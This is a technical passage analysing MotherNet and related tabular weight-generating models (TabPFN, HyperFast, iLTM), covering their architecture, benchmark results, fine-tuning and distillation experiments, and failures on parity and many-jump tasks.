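For a real table, the user runs the generator once and then trims the child network. The vehicle table needs only the first 18 rows of $A_1$ and the first 4 columns of $A_3$. Multiplying out the factors gives an ordinary network with 274,436 parameters, or about 650 for each of the 423 rows. Only 20,036 of the numbers used to build it are specific to this table, still about 47 per row. Anyone fitting a network this large by gradient descent would have to think about regularisation.

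One forward pass produces one child network, but Müller and colleagues use eight and average their predictions. Following TabPFN, they present the same table in several forms. A circular shift moves some columns from the front of the table to the back, and another shift renumbers the classes. The program can also replace a categorical column with one yes-or-no column per category (one-hot encoding) and transform continuous columns according to the rank of each value. With 18 columns and 4 classes, the shifts alone give 72 versions, and the program samples eight from all the combinations of these options.

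MotherNet's predictions depend on column order because its input matrix has separate learned weights for each position. Averaging the predictions of child networks generated from different column orders reduces this arbitrary variation. Using more child networks improves the predictions further, with diminishing returns, but makes both generation and prediction slower.

The eight children remain separate networks. Each query row passes through all of them, and MotherNet averages their outputs. This is a form of ensembling, a standard way to reduce overfitting in per-dataset training. MotherNet uses the same ensembling settings for every table, so the user has nothing to tune.

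### Limits on size

MotherNet accepts at most 100 columns and 10 classes. Both limits are built into the generator's matrices, so raising them would require new meta-training. One-hot encoding uses up the column limit quickly, since a single column of American states becomes 50 columns. The output is always a set of class probabilities, so the model cannot predict a continuous quantity such as a price.

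The number of rows has no fixed maximum, but memory limits it. Each attention layer compares every row with every other row, so 5,000 rows require 25 million comparisons per attention head and 30,000 rows require 900 million. Müller and colleagues could process up to 30,000 rows on the A100 and 100,000 on a CPU. They did not measure accuracy at those sizes, and write that the method does not scale well above about 5,000 rows.

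Newer models that predict directly can handle much larger tables. *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on synthetic tables of up to 60,000 rows. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, an overview by mindfulmodeler, puts TabICL's limit at about 500,000 rows, and that of TabPFN's second version at about 10,000 rows and 500 columns. These models arrange attention differently. MotherNet could in principle use a more efficient arrangement too, and Müller and colleagues point out that it has more options than TabPFN because its transformer only has to process the context.

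### What a fixed child gains and gives up

The main gain is faster prediction. Müller and colleagues timed the earlier version of MotherNet, with three child networks per table, against XGBoost. On a GPU, MotherNet predicted about four times as fast as XGBoost on average, while TabPFN was more than five times slower than XGBoost, so MotherNet was roughly 24 times as fast as TabPFN.

The difference comes from the number of multiplications per query row. By a rough count, a full-size child needs about 0.3 million, and eight children need about 2.5 million, however many rows the original table had. Even if TabPFN has stored the processed context, it applies nearly all of its roughly 26 million weights to every query row, and attention over 1,000 context rows adds about 12 million multiplications.

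Storing the context also takes space. The keys and values for 1,000 rows in twelve layers come to about 12 million numbers, nearly 40 times as many as one child network contains, and the child stays the same size as the table grows.

The advantage depends on how often the user needs predictions. When Müller and colleagues included the time to fit the model, TabPFN was 40 times as fast as XGBoost and MotherNet was 36 times as fast. Generating a network therefore saves no time for someone who wants one set of predictions for one table, but it saves a lot for a bank that scores every card payment with the same model.

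In the same comparison, a small network trained to imitate TabPFN predicted 21 times as fast as XGBoost and much faster than MotherNet. It was a single network with smaller layers. However, it had to be trained first, so fitting and predicting together took about as long as with XGBoost.

A child network is also easier to handle because it is an ordinary feed-forward network. Standard tools for inspecting neural networks work on it, and the user no longer needs the training rows to make predictions.

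However, the child network cannot access those rows when it makes a prediction. Suppose 5 of the 500 patients with a disease have an unusual form of it. When a query resembles them, TabPFN can put most of its attention on those five rows. MotherNet has to encode the pattern before it receives the query, in an average where the five rows make up 1% of the total. The transformer layers can spread information about the rare form to other rows before the averaging, but only if meta-training has trained them to preserve such patterns.

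A full-size table of 1,000 rows and 100 columns has 100,000 cells, and all the information the child network gets from them has to fit into the dataset embedding. Müller and colleagues call this a "rather severe bottleneck" in the earlier version, where the embedding had 2,048 numbers. But enlarging it did not improve their results, and they suggest that other parts of the architecture might also have to change.

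## MotherNet against networks trained by gradient descent

Müller and colleagues compared MotherNet with networks trained and tuned on each table, and with several other standard methods. They used 30 classification tables of 500 to 2,000 rows from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. Every method learned from half of each table and predicted the other half, over five random splits.

MotherNet used the same settings for every table, while most of the baselines were tuned for an hour per table by random hyperparameter search. The most similar baseline was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the same kind of feed-forward network as MotherNet's child networks, but trained by gradient descent. Its search covered one to three hidden layers of 16 to 512 units, the learning rate, 10 to 1,000 epochs, dropout of up to 0.3 and weight decay of up to 0.01.

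The scores are based on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Normalised AUC rescales each table so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. These are 8 of the 14 methods in the comparison, and a lower rank is better:

| Method | Average rank | Normalised AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 3.7 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
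| Small MLP trained on TabPFN's predictions | 4.8 | 0.802 | 0.885 |
| MotherNet, eight networks | 5.6 | 0.780 | 0.889 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 5.9 | 0.804 | 0.891 |
| MotherNet, one network | 6.5 | 0.716 | 0.887 |
| MLP, tuned | 7.3 | 0.744 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, tuned | 7.3 | 0.749 | 0.883 |
| MotherNet, one network, fine-tuned | 7.9 | 0.708 | 0.883 |

The paper's text does not match its table. Müller and colleagues write that MotherNet outperforms all the baselines, and that it beats the MLP trained on TabPFN's predictions in normalised AUC but not in rank. In the table, XGBoost is ahead of MotherNet on both AUC measures but behind on rank. The MLP trained on TabPFN's predictions also has a higher normalised AUC than MotherNet, which leads it only in raw AUC. MotherNet with eight networks beats the tuned MLP on all three measures.

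Even MotherNet's lead over the MLP could be partly luck. The gap in average rank is only 1.7, while the Nemenyi test, a common and rather cautious test for such differences, requires about 3.6 for significance with 14 methods and 30 tables.

The tuned MLP was also a fairly weak baseline. Logistic regression, which is linear, scored slightly higher, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the choice of tables. The MLP search left out most of the 13 regularisers that Kadra and colleagues combined, and its one-hour limit was much shorter than their four days. However, MotherNet took 0.14 seconds per table on the same kind of GPU, about 25,000 times less than the search, so even a tie would be a good result.

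HyperFast, another network that generates weights for tables, did much worse without further training. Its normalised AUC was 0.530, or 0.729 after gradient descent and an hour of tuning, even though its meta-training data included 18 of the 30 test tables.

MotherNet looked better on the separate validation tables, where it beat TabPFN in rank and normalised AUC. But Müller and colleagues had used those tables to choose MotherNet's architecture, which may account for some of the advantage. They did not run the MLP on these tables because tuning it on so many would have taken too much computation.

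### One network or eight

A single generated network had a lower normalised AUC than the tuned MLP (0.716 versus 0.744), but a better average rank and a higher raw AUC.

This can happen when a method usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. On a table of simulated climate-model crashes, the single child had an AUC of 0.94 and the MLP 0.91. On a table of faults in steel plates, the child had 0.91, the lowest of the 11 scores listed for that table, while the MLP had 0.95 and the best methods 0.96. If we rescale each table's listed scores to run from 0 to 1, the child beats the MLP by 0.3 on the first table and loses to it by 0.8 on the second.

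Averaging eight networks added 0.064 to MotherNet's normalised AUC, more than its 0.036 lead over the MLP. Networks trained by gradient descent also gain from averaging, as RealMLP did on TabArena. Müller and colleagues report no test of eight averaged MLPs, so it is unclear whether MotherNet would have kept its lead if both had been averaged.

Part of the gain from averaging also comes from correcting a weakness of MotherNet that TabPFN does not share. MotherNet's child networks work well only if some of them receive categorical columns in one-hot form, and Müller and colleagues write that this makes the additional averaging necessary. A single child network is about as good as one MLP after an hour of tuning, and MotherNet has a clear advantage only when it averages eight of them.

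### Larger tables

The TabZilla benchmark has more varied and often much larger tables. Müller and colleagues added MotherNet to the results its developers had published for other algorithms, each of which was allowed up to 30 hyperparameter settings and 10 hours of computing per table. Because their transformers need so much memory, MotherNet and TabPFN received at most 3,000 training rows from each table, while the other methods used all the rows.

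MotherNet ranked seventh of 20 methods by average rank, with a normalised AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 and 0.65 for the benchmark's two plain MLPs. ResNet and SAINT, which are more elaborate networks trained by gradient descent, had the same normalised AUC as MotherNet but ranked slightly ahead of it. CatBoost, XGBoost and random forests also ranked higher, though the differences among the top seven methods were not statistically significant. MotherNet ranked tenth by accuracy, behind four networks trained by gradient descent but ahead of both MLPs.

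A longer version of the ranking also includes the same methods without tuning. Hyperparameter tuning raised one MLP's normalised AUC from 0.54 to 0.71 and the other's from 0.66 to 0.77, but both remained below MotherNet, which scored 0.87 untuned.

The 3,000-row limit may explain some of the gap between MotherNet and the tree-based methods, but it cannot explain the gap between MotherNet and TabPFN, which ranked first under the same limit.

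### Training the child further

Müller and colleagues trained single child networks further by gradient descent on the same rows that the generator had received as input. They chose the learning rate, weight decay, dropout, number of epochs and column encoding with an hour of search per table. Normalised AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.708, and the average rank worsened from 6.5 to 7.9.

Müller and colleagues report that, in their search, training either changed the generated weights so much that the result was equivalent to an ordinary MLP, or left them unchanged. They hypothesise that the generator supplies a learned regularisation, which gradient descent on the training rows then removes.

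The one-input regression example shows how that would work. Let the generator's weight be $m$ times the least-squares estimate. With $S = 4$ and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 4$, its expected squared error is

$$(1-m)^2\tau^2 + m^2$$

For tasks with $\tau^2 = 1$, the ideal generator outputs $m = 1/2$, with an error of 0.50. Gradient descent on the context rows moves the weight towards the least-squares estimate, where $m = 1$. The error rises to 0.625 at $m = 3/4$ and 1.00 at $m = 1$. Every step lowers the training loss but raises the error on new rows, so any fine-tuning makes the generated weight worse. With the right weight decay penalty, the gradient is zero at the generated weight, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

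The same steps help when the generator's prior is wrong. On tasks with $\tau^2 = 25$, the generated weight has an error of 6.5, and training all the way to $m = 1$ reduces it to 1.0. Fine-tuning should therefore help on tables where the generated child network is poor and hurt on tables where it is good.

The results on individual tables loosely fit this pattern, though the differences are small and the numbers are rounded. Fine-tuning raised AUC from 0.91 to 0.93 on steel plates, where the single child was far behind the tuned MLP, and from 0.97 to 0.98 on "car", where the child was also behind. On the climate table and three tables about software defects, where the child had been ahead, AUC fell by about 0.01 each.

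Noisy tuning probably also contributed. The search could leave the generated weights almost unchanged, so with reliable validation scores, fine-tuning should never have done much worse than the starting network. The lower test score means that the search sometimes chose a setting that looked better only on the validation data. The experiment therefore combines the harm from gradient descent with the harm from choosing its settings on a few hundred rows.

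Fine-tuning a whole transformer gives a similar result on small tables. den Breejen, Bae and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of the original TabPFN on TabZilla tables in *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers*. The fine-tuned model beat the unmodified one on 47% of tables with fewer than 1,000 rows and on 73% of larger ones. MotherNet's 30 tests used 250 to 1,000 training rows, a range where fine-tuning helps little. Müller and colleagues also expect that the result might not hold for larger datasets.

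The two fine-tuning procedures differ in which rows they use to compute the loss, and this matters for regularisation. At every step, den Breejen and colleagues drew a new random split of the training table, used 80% as context and computed the loss on the other 20%, as in meta-training. They also used early stopping based on validation loss, which could end fine-tuning immediately. MotherNet's child networks were fine-tuned on rows that had already determined their weights, so ignoring the noise in those rows no longer reduced the loss.

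### Keeping gradient descent and changing the labels

The second experiment kept per-dataset gradient descent but changed the training targets. For each table, Müller and colleagues distilled TabPFN's predicted probabilities into a small MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units and at most about 30,000 parameters, using the same settings throughout. The distilled MLP reached a normalised AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.744 for the MLP trained on the raw labels with an hour of tuning.

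Müller and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's probabilities provide enough regularisation by themselves. Suppose 70% of patients with certain test results have a disease, and one such patient in the training set has it and is labelled "positive". If a network trained on that label raises its prediction for this patient from 70% to 99%, its loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01, so gradient descent pushes it towards overconfidence. If the target is a probability of 0.7 instead, the loss is lowest at 70%, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at 99%. The network can therefore fit such targets perfectly without fitting the noise in the labels.

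This works only if the teacher has removed the noise. If a row's own label is in the teacher's context, the teacher can partly copy it. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports that such predictions are overconfident. Its remedy is to divide the rows into parts and have the teacher label each part using only the other parts as context. Müller and colleagues mention no such step, so their small network may have been trained on some of the noise and could perhaps have done better.

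The distilled MLP's performance weakens the argument that MotherNet avoids overfitting because it uses no gradient descent on the new table. The MLP was trained by gradient descent on each table, with no per-table tuning, and did about as well as MotherNet, with better rank and normalised AUC but worse raw AUC. Both networks draw on TabPFN's synthetic prior, MotherNet through its generated weights and the distilled MLP through its training targets.

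The distillation result also suggests that the size of the child network does not limit MotherNet. A full-size child has about ten times as many parameters as the distilled network. If the distilled network's 30,000 parameters can hold most of what TabPFN infers from a table, any shortfall in MotherNet relative to TabPFN more likely comes from the generator, which has to find suitable weights in a single pass.

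Müller and colleagues chose the distilled network's architecture once, on the validation tables, whereas the ordinary MLP got its settings from a noisy search on each table. The two networks therefore differ in both their training targets and how their settings were chosen, and Müller and colleagues did not test the same fixed network on raw labels. The distilled network also did much worse than MotherNet on a few tables, which lowered its raw AUC. Müller and colleagues think the likely reason is gradient descent's sensitivity to its settings, which distillation had not completely removed.

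A synthetic prior can also help choose an ordinary model's hyperparameters. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, tried 4,000 hyperparameter configurations on 4,000 tables from TabICLv2's prior and kept a small set that did well together. A user then tries only that set on a new table. On TabArena, these sets beat random sets of any size, up to all 4,000 configurations. On the harder BeyondArena, three of the four models, including an MLP, gained 5 to 28 Elo points, and the chosen sets did worse than random ones on some groups of tables. A few well-chosen hyperparameters probably give an MLP much less information about the prior than a probability for every row does.

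Prior Labs now offers distillation to its users, but Chistyakov and colleagues write that it has yet to bring significant improvements in performance.

*TabDistill* (2025) combines weight generation with per-table training. It passes TabPFN's internal encoding of the table through a learned map that outputs an MLP's weights, much as MotherNet's decoder does. But it trains the map on the target table itself, computing the loss on the same rows that TabPFN encoded, and then fine-tunes the MLP for another 100 epochs. Nothing in that loss penalises fitting noise, so any protection has to come from TabPFN's encoding, from shuffling the columns at each epoch, or from stopping after a fixed number of epochs.

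### Rules that MotherNet could not learn

The validation tables included some on which MotherNet and TabPFN both failed badly. On the three worst, the AUCs were:

| Table | MotherNet | TabPFN | Distilled MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity5_plus_5 | 0.453 | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.992 |
| teachingAssistant | 0.679 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.940 |
| schizo | 0.616 | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.796 |

The distilled MLP failed along with its teacher, TabPFN. It fitted TabPFN's probabilities, which did not contain the pattern, so gradient descent could not recover it.

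In parity5_plus_5, every column is 0 or 1. The label depends on whether the number of ones among five of the columns is odd or even, and the other columns are irrelevant. Changing any one of the five values reverses the label, so any four of them give no information about it without the fifth. Müller and colleagues removed the irrelevant columns, but the scores did not improve.

The child network could represent this rule. Let $s$ be the number of ones among the five bits, and write $(z)_+$ for relu applied to $z$. Then

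$$s - 2(s-1)_+ + 2(s-2)_+ - 2(s-3)_+ + 2(s-4)_+$$

equals 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. Five hidden units are enough, and MotherNet's children have 512 in each layer. The required matrices also fit within the limit of rank 32.

TabPFN's original prior would hardly ever produce a five-bit parity table. Of the $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a yes-or-no label to every combination of five bits, only two are parity rules. The prior also favours simple causal graphs and random networks in which changing one input does not usually reverse the effect of another. *TabPFN* (2022) presents the design of such a prior as the replacement for weight decay, dropout and limits on tree depth, but on a parity table the prior heavily penalises the correct answer.

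An exact Bayesian predictor would still learn parity if the prior gave it any reasonable probability. Each noise-free row doubles the odds of the parity rule against random coin-flip labels. Even with a prior probability of 1 in $2^{100}$, the rule would be overwhelmingly favoured over coin flips after 200 rows. A trained transformer is not guaranteed to do the same. If parity is almost absent from millions of training tables, getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the meta-training loss, so training does little to make the network learn the calculation. The failure is therefore probably an amortisation error as well as a mismatch with the prior.

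The failures on the other two tables have a different cause. Each table has one very informative column, and the label changes abruptly many times as that column's value increases. In teachingAssistant the column is an ID number, and nearby IDs often have the same label. A tree can split the range of IDs into many pieces and predict each one separately, but the original prior tends to produce random smooth functions with few bends, which cannot fit so many jumps.

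The validation set also contains "tae", which appears to be the same table without the ID column. It has the same 151 rows and three classes but one column fewer. On "tae", XGBoost had an AUC of 0.708 and MotherNet 0.650. Including the ID column thus raises AUC by about 0.23 for XGBoost and 0.03 for MotherNet.

Müller and colleagues point out that both tables could be considered faulty, because an ID column leaks the answer. A teacher evaluated next year would get a new ID, so the learned pattern might be useless. Ignoring the column may well be better in practice, although it lowers the score on a random split. But when the jumps are real, the user has no setting to make the generator fit them.

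### Testing the two failures separately

Müller and colleagues generated two families of artificial tables to isolate the causes. They compared TabPFN and MotherNet with a random forest and an MLP, both at their default settings, on 20 tables at each level of difficulty.

The first family has a single column with 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label flips at random cut-off points, and more cut-offs make the task harder. As their number grew, TabPFN and MotherNet lost accuracy much faster than the random forest. The default MLP, which is trained by gradient descent, did slightly worse than MotherNet, so this weakness is not specific to generated weights. Müller and colleagues note that learning many jumps might require tuning the architecture.

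In the second family, every row is a string of ten bits, and the label follows a rule such as "bits 2 and 7 are on and bit 4 is off, or bits 1, 3 and 9 are off". The rank of a rule is the number of bits in each clause. The program adds random clauses until at least a third of the rows satisfy one of them, which takes one clause at rank 1, about four at rank 3 and about thirteen at rank 5. At rank 10 each clause describes a single row, so the training rows contain no information about the others.

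TabPFN and MotherNet again got worse much faster than the random forest as the rank increased, but this time the default MLP learned the rules easily, without tuning. This is the paper's clearest case of per-dataset gradient descent succeeding where the generator fails. The kind of network MotherNet generates can represent the rules, and gradient descent can learn them from the rows, but MotherNet did not learn to output such weights during meta-training.

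MotherNet does well on some logical rules. One table in the 30-table test lists final positions in noughts and crosses, and the task is to predict whether the first player has won, which means holding all three squares in at least one of eight lines. MotherNet had an AUC of 0.99 on this table and TabPFN 0.96. But logistic regression's AUC rounded to 1.00, so a weighted sum of the squares is nearly sufficient for real final positions, whereas parity can't be predicted this way.

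### Whether newer priors have solved this

As remedies, Müller and colleagues proposed adding similar tables to the synthetic prior and changing the architecture, for example with Fourier features. Fourier features replace a number with its sines and cosines at several frequencies, so the network can receive very different inputs for two nearby values. Later models have tried both remedies.

Many developers have added decision trees to the prior. den Breejen and colleagues fit a tree of depth up to 25 to 1,024 rows of pure noise, then use it to label new random rows, which gives very jagged boundaries. *Mitra* (2025) draws the split columns and thresholds of its trees directly at random. For the tree-based part of TabICL's prior, Qu and colleagues fit small XGBoost models to random targets.

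Adding such tables to the training data may not be enough to improve predictions made in one pass. On 16 benchmark tables with numerical and categorical columns, den Breejen and colleagues compared a transformer trained on TabPFN's prior with one trained on a mixture of that prior and the tree-labelled tables. Without fine-tuning, their normalised accuracies were almost equal, at 0.481 and 0.473. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.842 and the other 0.775. Training on the tree-labelled tables seems to have helped only after gradient descent on the target table.

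TabPFN itself has improved on parity. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested its second version on tables whose label was the parity of all the columns. Given ten columns and 127 training rows, about 12% of all possible combinations, it predicted the rest with over 99% accuracy. According to Chistyakov and colleagues, this version's prior added decision trees and functions that cut values into ranges. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN was better than the baselines at recovering rules built from interactions of up to three bits, even from noisy data.

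Progress on jumps was slower. McCarter found no sign that the first TabPFN could detect a label that alternates regularly along one column. As the number of cycles in the training data grew, its predictions moved towards 50%, as they would if it treated rapid alternation as noise. McCarter judged the second version's predictions on such simple one-column tables to be worse. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, which introduced that version, states that tree-based methods are likely to do better on regression tables that are far from smooth.

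The most recent tests come from Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family*, published in November 2026. One test uses the parity of eight bits. In the other, the label is the sign of $\sin(50x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, which makes 99 jumps, and four columns of noise accompany $x$. Both tables have 2,000 rows, with about 5% of the labels flipped. The figures show how much accuracy each model loses between an easy version of the task and the hard one, as a percentage of the best possible accuracy:

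| Model | Loss on 8-bit parity | Loss on 99 jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Seldon | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Seldon-Mini | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| TabFM | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Xiaomi-TabLDM | 0.0 | 36.6 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| Causilo | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 46.7 | 9.6 |
| TabICLv2 | 33.6 | 47.0 |

Some current models have solved both problems and others have solved neither. Neuralk-AI designed and ran these tests itself and did not include TabPFN-3.5 or any tree-based method.

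TabICLv2 fails both tests even though its prior contains tree ensembles. The older TabICL prior suggests why trees alone may not help. Its XGBoost models have at most four trees, each of depth at most four. Each tree can make at most 15 cuts along one column, so a model's output can jump at most 60 times along that column, and usually far fewer. TabICLv2's prior also includes products of columns. Parity is a product of columns if the bits are written as 1 and −1, but products of eight columns may be too rare in the prior for the network to learn them.

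Seldon, Seldon-Mini and TabFM, the three models that do well on both tests, all use Fourier features, the change in architecture that Müller and colleagues proposed. Seldon's prior also includes piecewise-constant functions, and no experiment separates the effect of the Fourier features from the effect of the prior.

All the models in these tests can use the table's rows again for each query, whereas MotherNet would have to store all 99 jump positions in the child network's weights. Training on a wider prior would reward storing them, but MotherNet's class averages might still lose the positions.

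## HyperFast and iLTM, which generate weights and then train them

Further training made MotherNet's child networks slightly worse, but two other weight generators for tables, HyperFast and iLTM, get their best results when the generated weights are trained further. HyperFast came first (Bonet, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2024), and three of its four authors also worked on iLTM. Both systems use the same kind of meta-training loss as MotherNet, computed on held-out rows, but they learn from real tables instead of synthetic ones.

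### How HyperFast generates a network

A generator for tables has to accept any number of columns. MotherNet pads every row with zeros to 100 columns. HyperFast standardises the columns, multiplies each row $x$ by a random matrix $W$ and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{relu}(Wx)$$

The output always consists of 32,768 numbers, called random features, however many columns the table has. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these features vary most across the labelled rows, and HyperFast keeps each row's position along the first 784. The first of these 784 numbers always describes the direction of greatest variation, so a given input has a similar role in every table, and the original order of the columns doesn't matter. When Bonet and colleagues removed both steps, average balanced accuracy on their test tables fell from 81.5% to 73.7%.

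The child network has three layers, which HyperFast generates one at a time. For the first layer, a small feed-forward network takes each labelled row, its label, the mean of all the rows and the mean of the row's class, and outputs one vector per row. HyperFast averages these vectors, and a linear map turns the average into the layer's weights. HyperFast then passes the labelled rows through the new layer and uses the results to generate the next one. For the last layer, it averages the vectors within each class and uses each class's average to set the weights that compute that class's score.

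Rows therefore influence one another only through averages and principal components, whereas in MotherNet every row can attend to every other row. HyperFast's design is closer to a conditional neural process and needs less compute for large tables, though one pass still takes at most 2,048 rows.

HyperFast also generates full weight matrices. Each of the two hidden layers has $784 \times 784 + 784 = 615{,}440$ weights and biases. Producing them from a 1,024-dimensional vector takes about 630 million weights per layer, which accounts for nearly all of the generator's 1.27 billion parameters. Keeping only the first 512 principal components shrank the generator to 547 million parameters and lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, so much of that size seems unnecessary.

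A final component finds the query's nearest neighbour among the labelled rows and adds a learned amount to the score of that neighbour's class, so a child network that uses it has to keep some of the training data. When the linear layers were given random weights, so that predictions depended on this lookup alone, balanced accuracy was 72.2%, about nine points lower than with the generated weights.

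### Meta-training on 83 tables

The published HyperFast model was trained on 83 tables, 30 of which are slices of a single dog DNA dataset. Over 100,000 training steps, each table came up at least 1,200 times on average, though with different samples of rows. Bonet and colleagues found that the generator tended to overfit these tables when training ran very long. They kept the version that did best on separate validation tables, so the developers applied early stopping once instead of each user applying it.

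In the HyperFast paper's own tests, HyperFast did well when it had time to average several networks and fine-tune them. On 15 mostly larger tables, its balanced accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 81.2% for a tuned network of the same architecture that started from random weights. Some of that lead probably comes from averaging. The lead averaged 4.8 points on the five tables of human DNA segments and 1.4 points on the other ten. The dog DNA tables used in meta-training have the same number of columns and classes as the human ones, which may have helped.

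A 2023 workshop abstract, also called *HyperFast*, describes good results "with little to no fine-tuning". The test by Müller and colleagues on 30 small tables does not support this. Without fine-tuning, HyperFast had a normalised AUC of 0.530, and only a nearest-neighbour classifier scored lower. Default fine-tuning raised HyperFast's score to 0.681.

HyperFast was meta-trained on 18 of these tables, and the published lists show that another seven were among the validation tables used to choose its final version. Only five were entirely new, so unfamiliar data are unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. HyperFast, like MotherNet, was trained for generalisation, so training for that objective does not by itself guarantee good weights from a single pass.

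### What iLTM adds

*iLTM* (Bonet, Comajoan Cara and colleagues, 2025; published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026) keeps HyperFast's random features and layer-by-layer generation but reduces the number of principal components to 512. It mainly adds inputs built from decision trees, a retrieval step and a much larger meta-training collection.

iLTM builds the tree inputs by fitting a boosted-tree model, XGBoost or CatBoost, to the new table. Each row ends up in one leaf of every tree. If a tree has five leaves and a patient's row falls into the second, that tree contributes the code 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. iLTM joins the codes from all the trees and feeds them into the random features. The codes change abruptly wherever a tree splits, which helps the child network fit the kind of jumps that MotherNet failed to fit.

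iLTM fits trees to each dataset before it generates any weights, and this training needs its own regularisation. iLTM stops adding trees after 50 rounds without improvement. On tables with at least 2,000 rows, it fits the trees to half of the rows and generates the network from the other half, so that the network isn't generated from rows whose noise the trees may already have fitted. Users can also skip the trees and use ordinary preprocessing.

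The retrieval step mixes the child's output $f(x)$ with the labels of similar training rows:

$$\text{scores}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of row $i$, written as a one in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere. The weights $a_i(x)$ come from a softmax over $s_i/\tau$, where $s_i$ is the similarity between row $i$ and the query inside the child network, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the default $\tau = 2$, the most similar row gets at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the least similar one, so retrieval only weakly favours similar rows.

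Versions with retrieval won on only 11 of 36 classification tables but on 23 of 27 regression tables. Bonet and colleagues recommend using validation data to decide whether to use retrieval, which adds a choice for each user.

### Generated weights as a starting point

Bonet and colleagues measured what the generator contributes by comparing three ways of setting the same child network's weights on five tables. Two of the three used gradient descent on the full training set, with early stopping.

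| Child network | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Mean fit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated weights, no training | 0.803 | 0.129 | 3 seconds |
| Random weights, then training | 0.826 | 0.167 | 94 seconds |
| Generated weights, then training | 0.856 | 0.134 | 27 seconds |

On average, generated weights without training did worse than conventional training, but training that started from them produced a better network in less than a third of the time. The evidence for the 0.03 gain in AUC is weak, because the standard deviations are four to six times as large. Much of that spread must come from some tables being harder than others, which affects all three methods. The paper does not report this comparison for each table, so it is unclear how consistent the gain was. The time saving is also uncertain, because the 94-second average has a standard deviation of 247 seconds, and a few very long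 runs probably account for most of it.

The generated weights look better in another test on the same five tables. A single generated network without training had an AUC of 0.859 with ordinary preprocessing and 0.808 with tree inputs, a difference about as large as the effect of fine-tuning in the main comparison. But across a wider set of validation tables, tree inputs were ahead before fine-tuning, and ordinary preprocessing caught up with or overtook them afterwards.

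Fine-tuning still gave the largest improvement in this test. Bonet and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.855 with either kind of input by averaging four networks and adding retrieval. Fine-tuning then raised the AUC to 0.927 with ordinary preprocessing and 0.896 with tree inputs. It also increased the fit time with ordinary preprocessing from 6 seconds to 263.

The one-input regression example shows how a starting point can regularise training. Suppose every input is 1 or −1, and let $w_{LS}$ be the least-squares weight. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on half the average squared error gives, after $t$ steps from a starting weight $w_0$,

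$$w_t = w_{LS} + (1-\eta)^t\,(w_0 - w_{LS})$$

This is a weighted average of the starting weight and the least-squares weight. With $\eta = 0.1$, the starting weight makes up 35% of the average after 10 steps and 1% after 44. Stopping early therefore shrinks the result towards the starting weight. When that is a generated weight instead of zero, the network keeps part of what the generator learned from other tables. How much it keeps depends on the step size and the number of steps, which somebody has to choose for each dataset.

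Unlike MAML, HyperFast and iLTM compute their meta-training loss before any fine-tuning. So meta-training doesn't optimise the generated weights as a starting point for gradient descent, although they work as one, and it doesn't protect against overfitting during fine-tuning.

### More real tables

iLTM's collection comes from about 5,000 classification tables on OpenML. Bonet and colleagues discarded any table whose name closely resembled that of a test table, or that had the same numbers of rows and columns. They also took five random rows from each test table and discarded every candidate that contained one of them. After further checks for extreme sizes, 1,806 tables remained.

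To separate the effect of the larger collection from the effect of the new design, they retrained HyperFast on the same 1,806 tables. They then tested all three models on the 36 tables of TabZilla Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for standard methods:

| Model | Meta-training tables | Mean AUC | Tables won against iLTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFast | 83 | 0.875 | 5 |
| HyperFast, retrained | 1,806 | 0.889 | 7 |
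| iLTM | 1,806 | 0.914 | not applicable |

On these figures, the larger collection accounts for about a third of the gap between the original HyperFast and iLTM. The true share may be greater because, according to the published lists, the original HyperFast's meta-training set included 13 of the 36 test tables, which gave it an unfair advantage. The larger collection excludes test tables.

Some of the remaining two thirds of iLTM's lead may come from longer training on each table rather than from its trees and retrieval. HyperFast's search allowed at most 128 steps of fine-tuning, while iLTM uses up to 1,024 by default. In the original HyperFast experiments, the best results came from large ensembles in which each network had 1,024 steps.

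Bonet and colleagues also varied the number of tables used to meta-train iLTM and report that accuracy on validation tables rose consistently with it, though they show this only as a curve. The trend agrees with the linear-regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where generalising to new tasks took roughly 16,000 training tasks or more. Real tables are much more varied than those tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but iLTM's 1,806 tables could easily be too few to generalise well.

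### From classes to numbers

iLTM's generator learned only from classification tables, but Bonet and colleagues adapted it to regression, where the label is a number. They gave it the standardised label in place of the class code and the overall mean in place of the class means. The generated weights needed some fine-tuning before they predicted accurately.

After fine-tuning, the typical error on five validation tables was 46% lower than for the same network trained from random weights, and training took 24 seconds instead of 47. This suggests that some of what the generator learned about tables does not depend on the kind of label.

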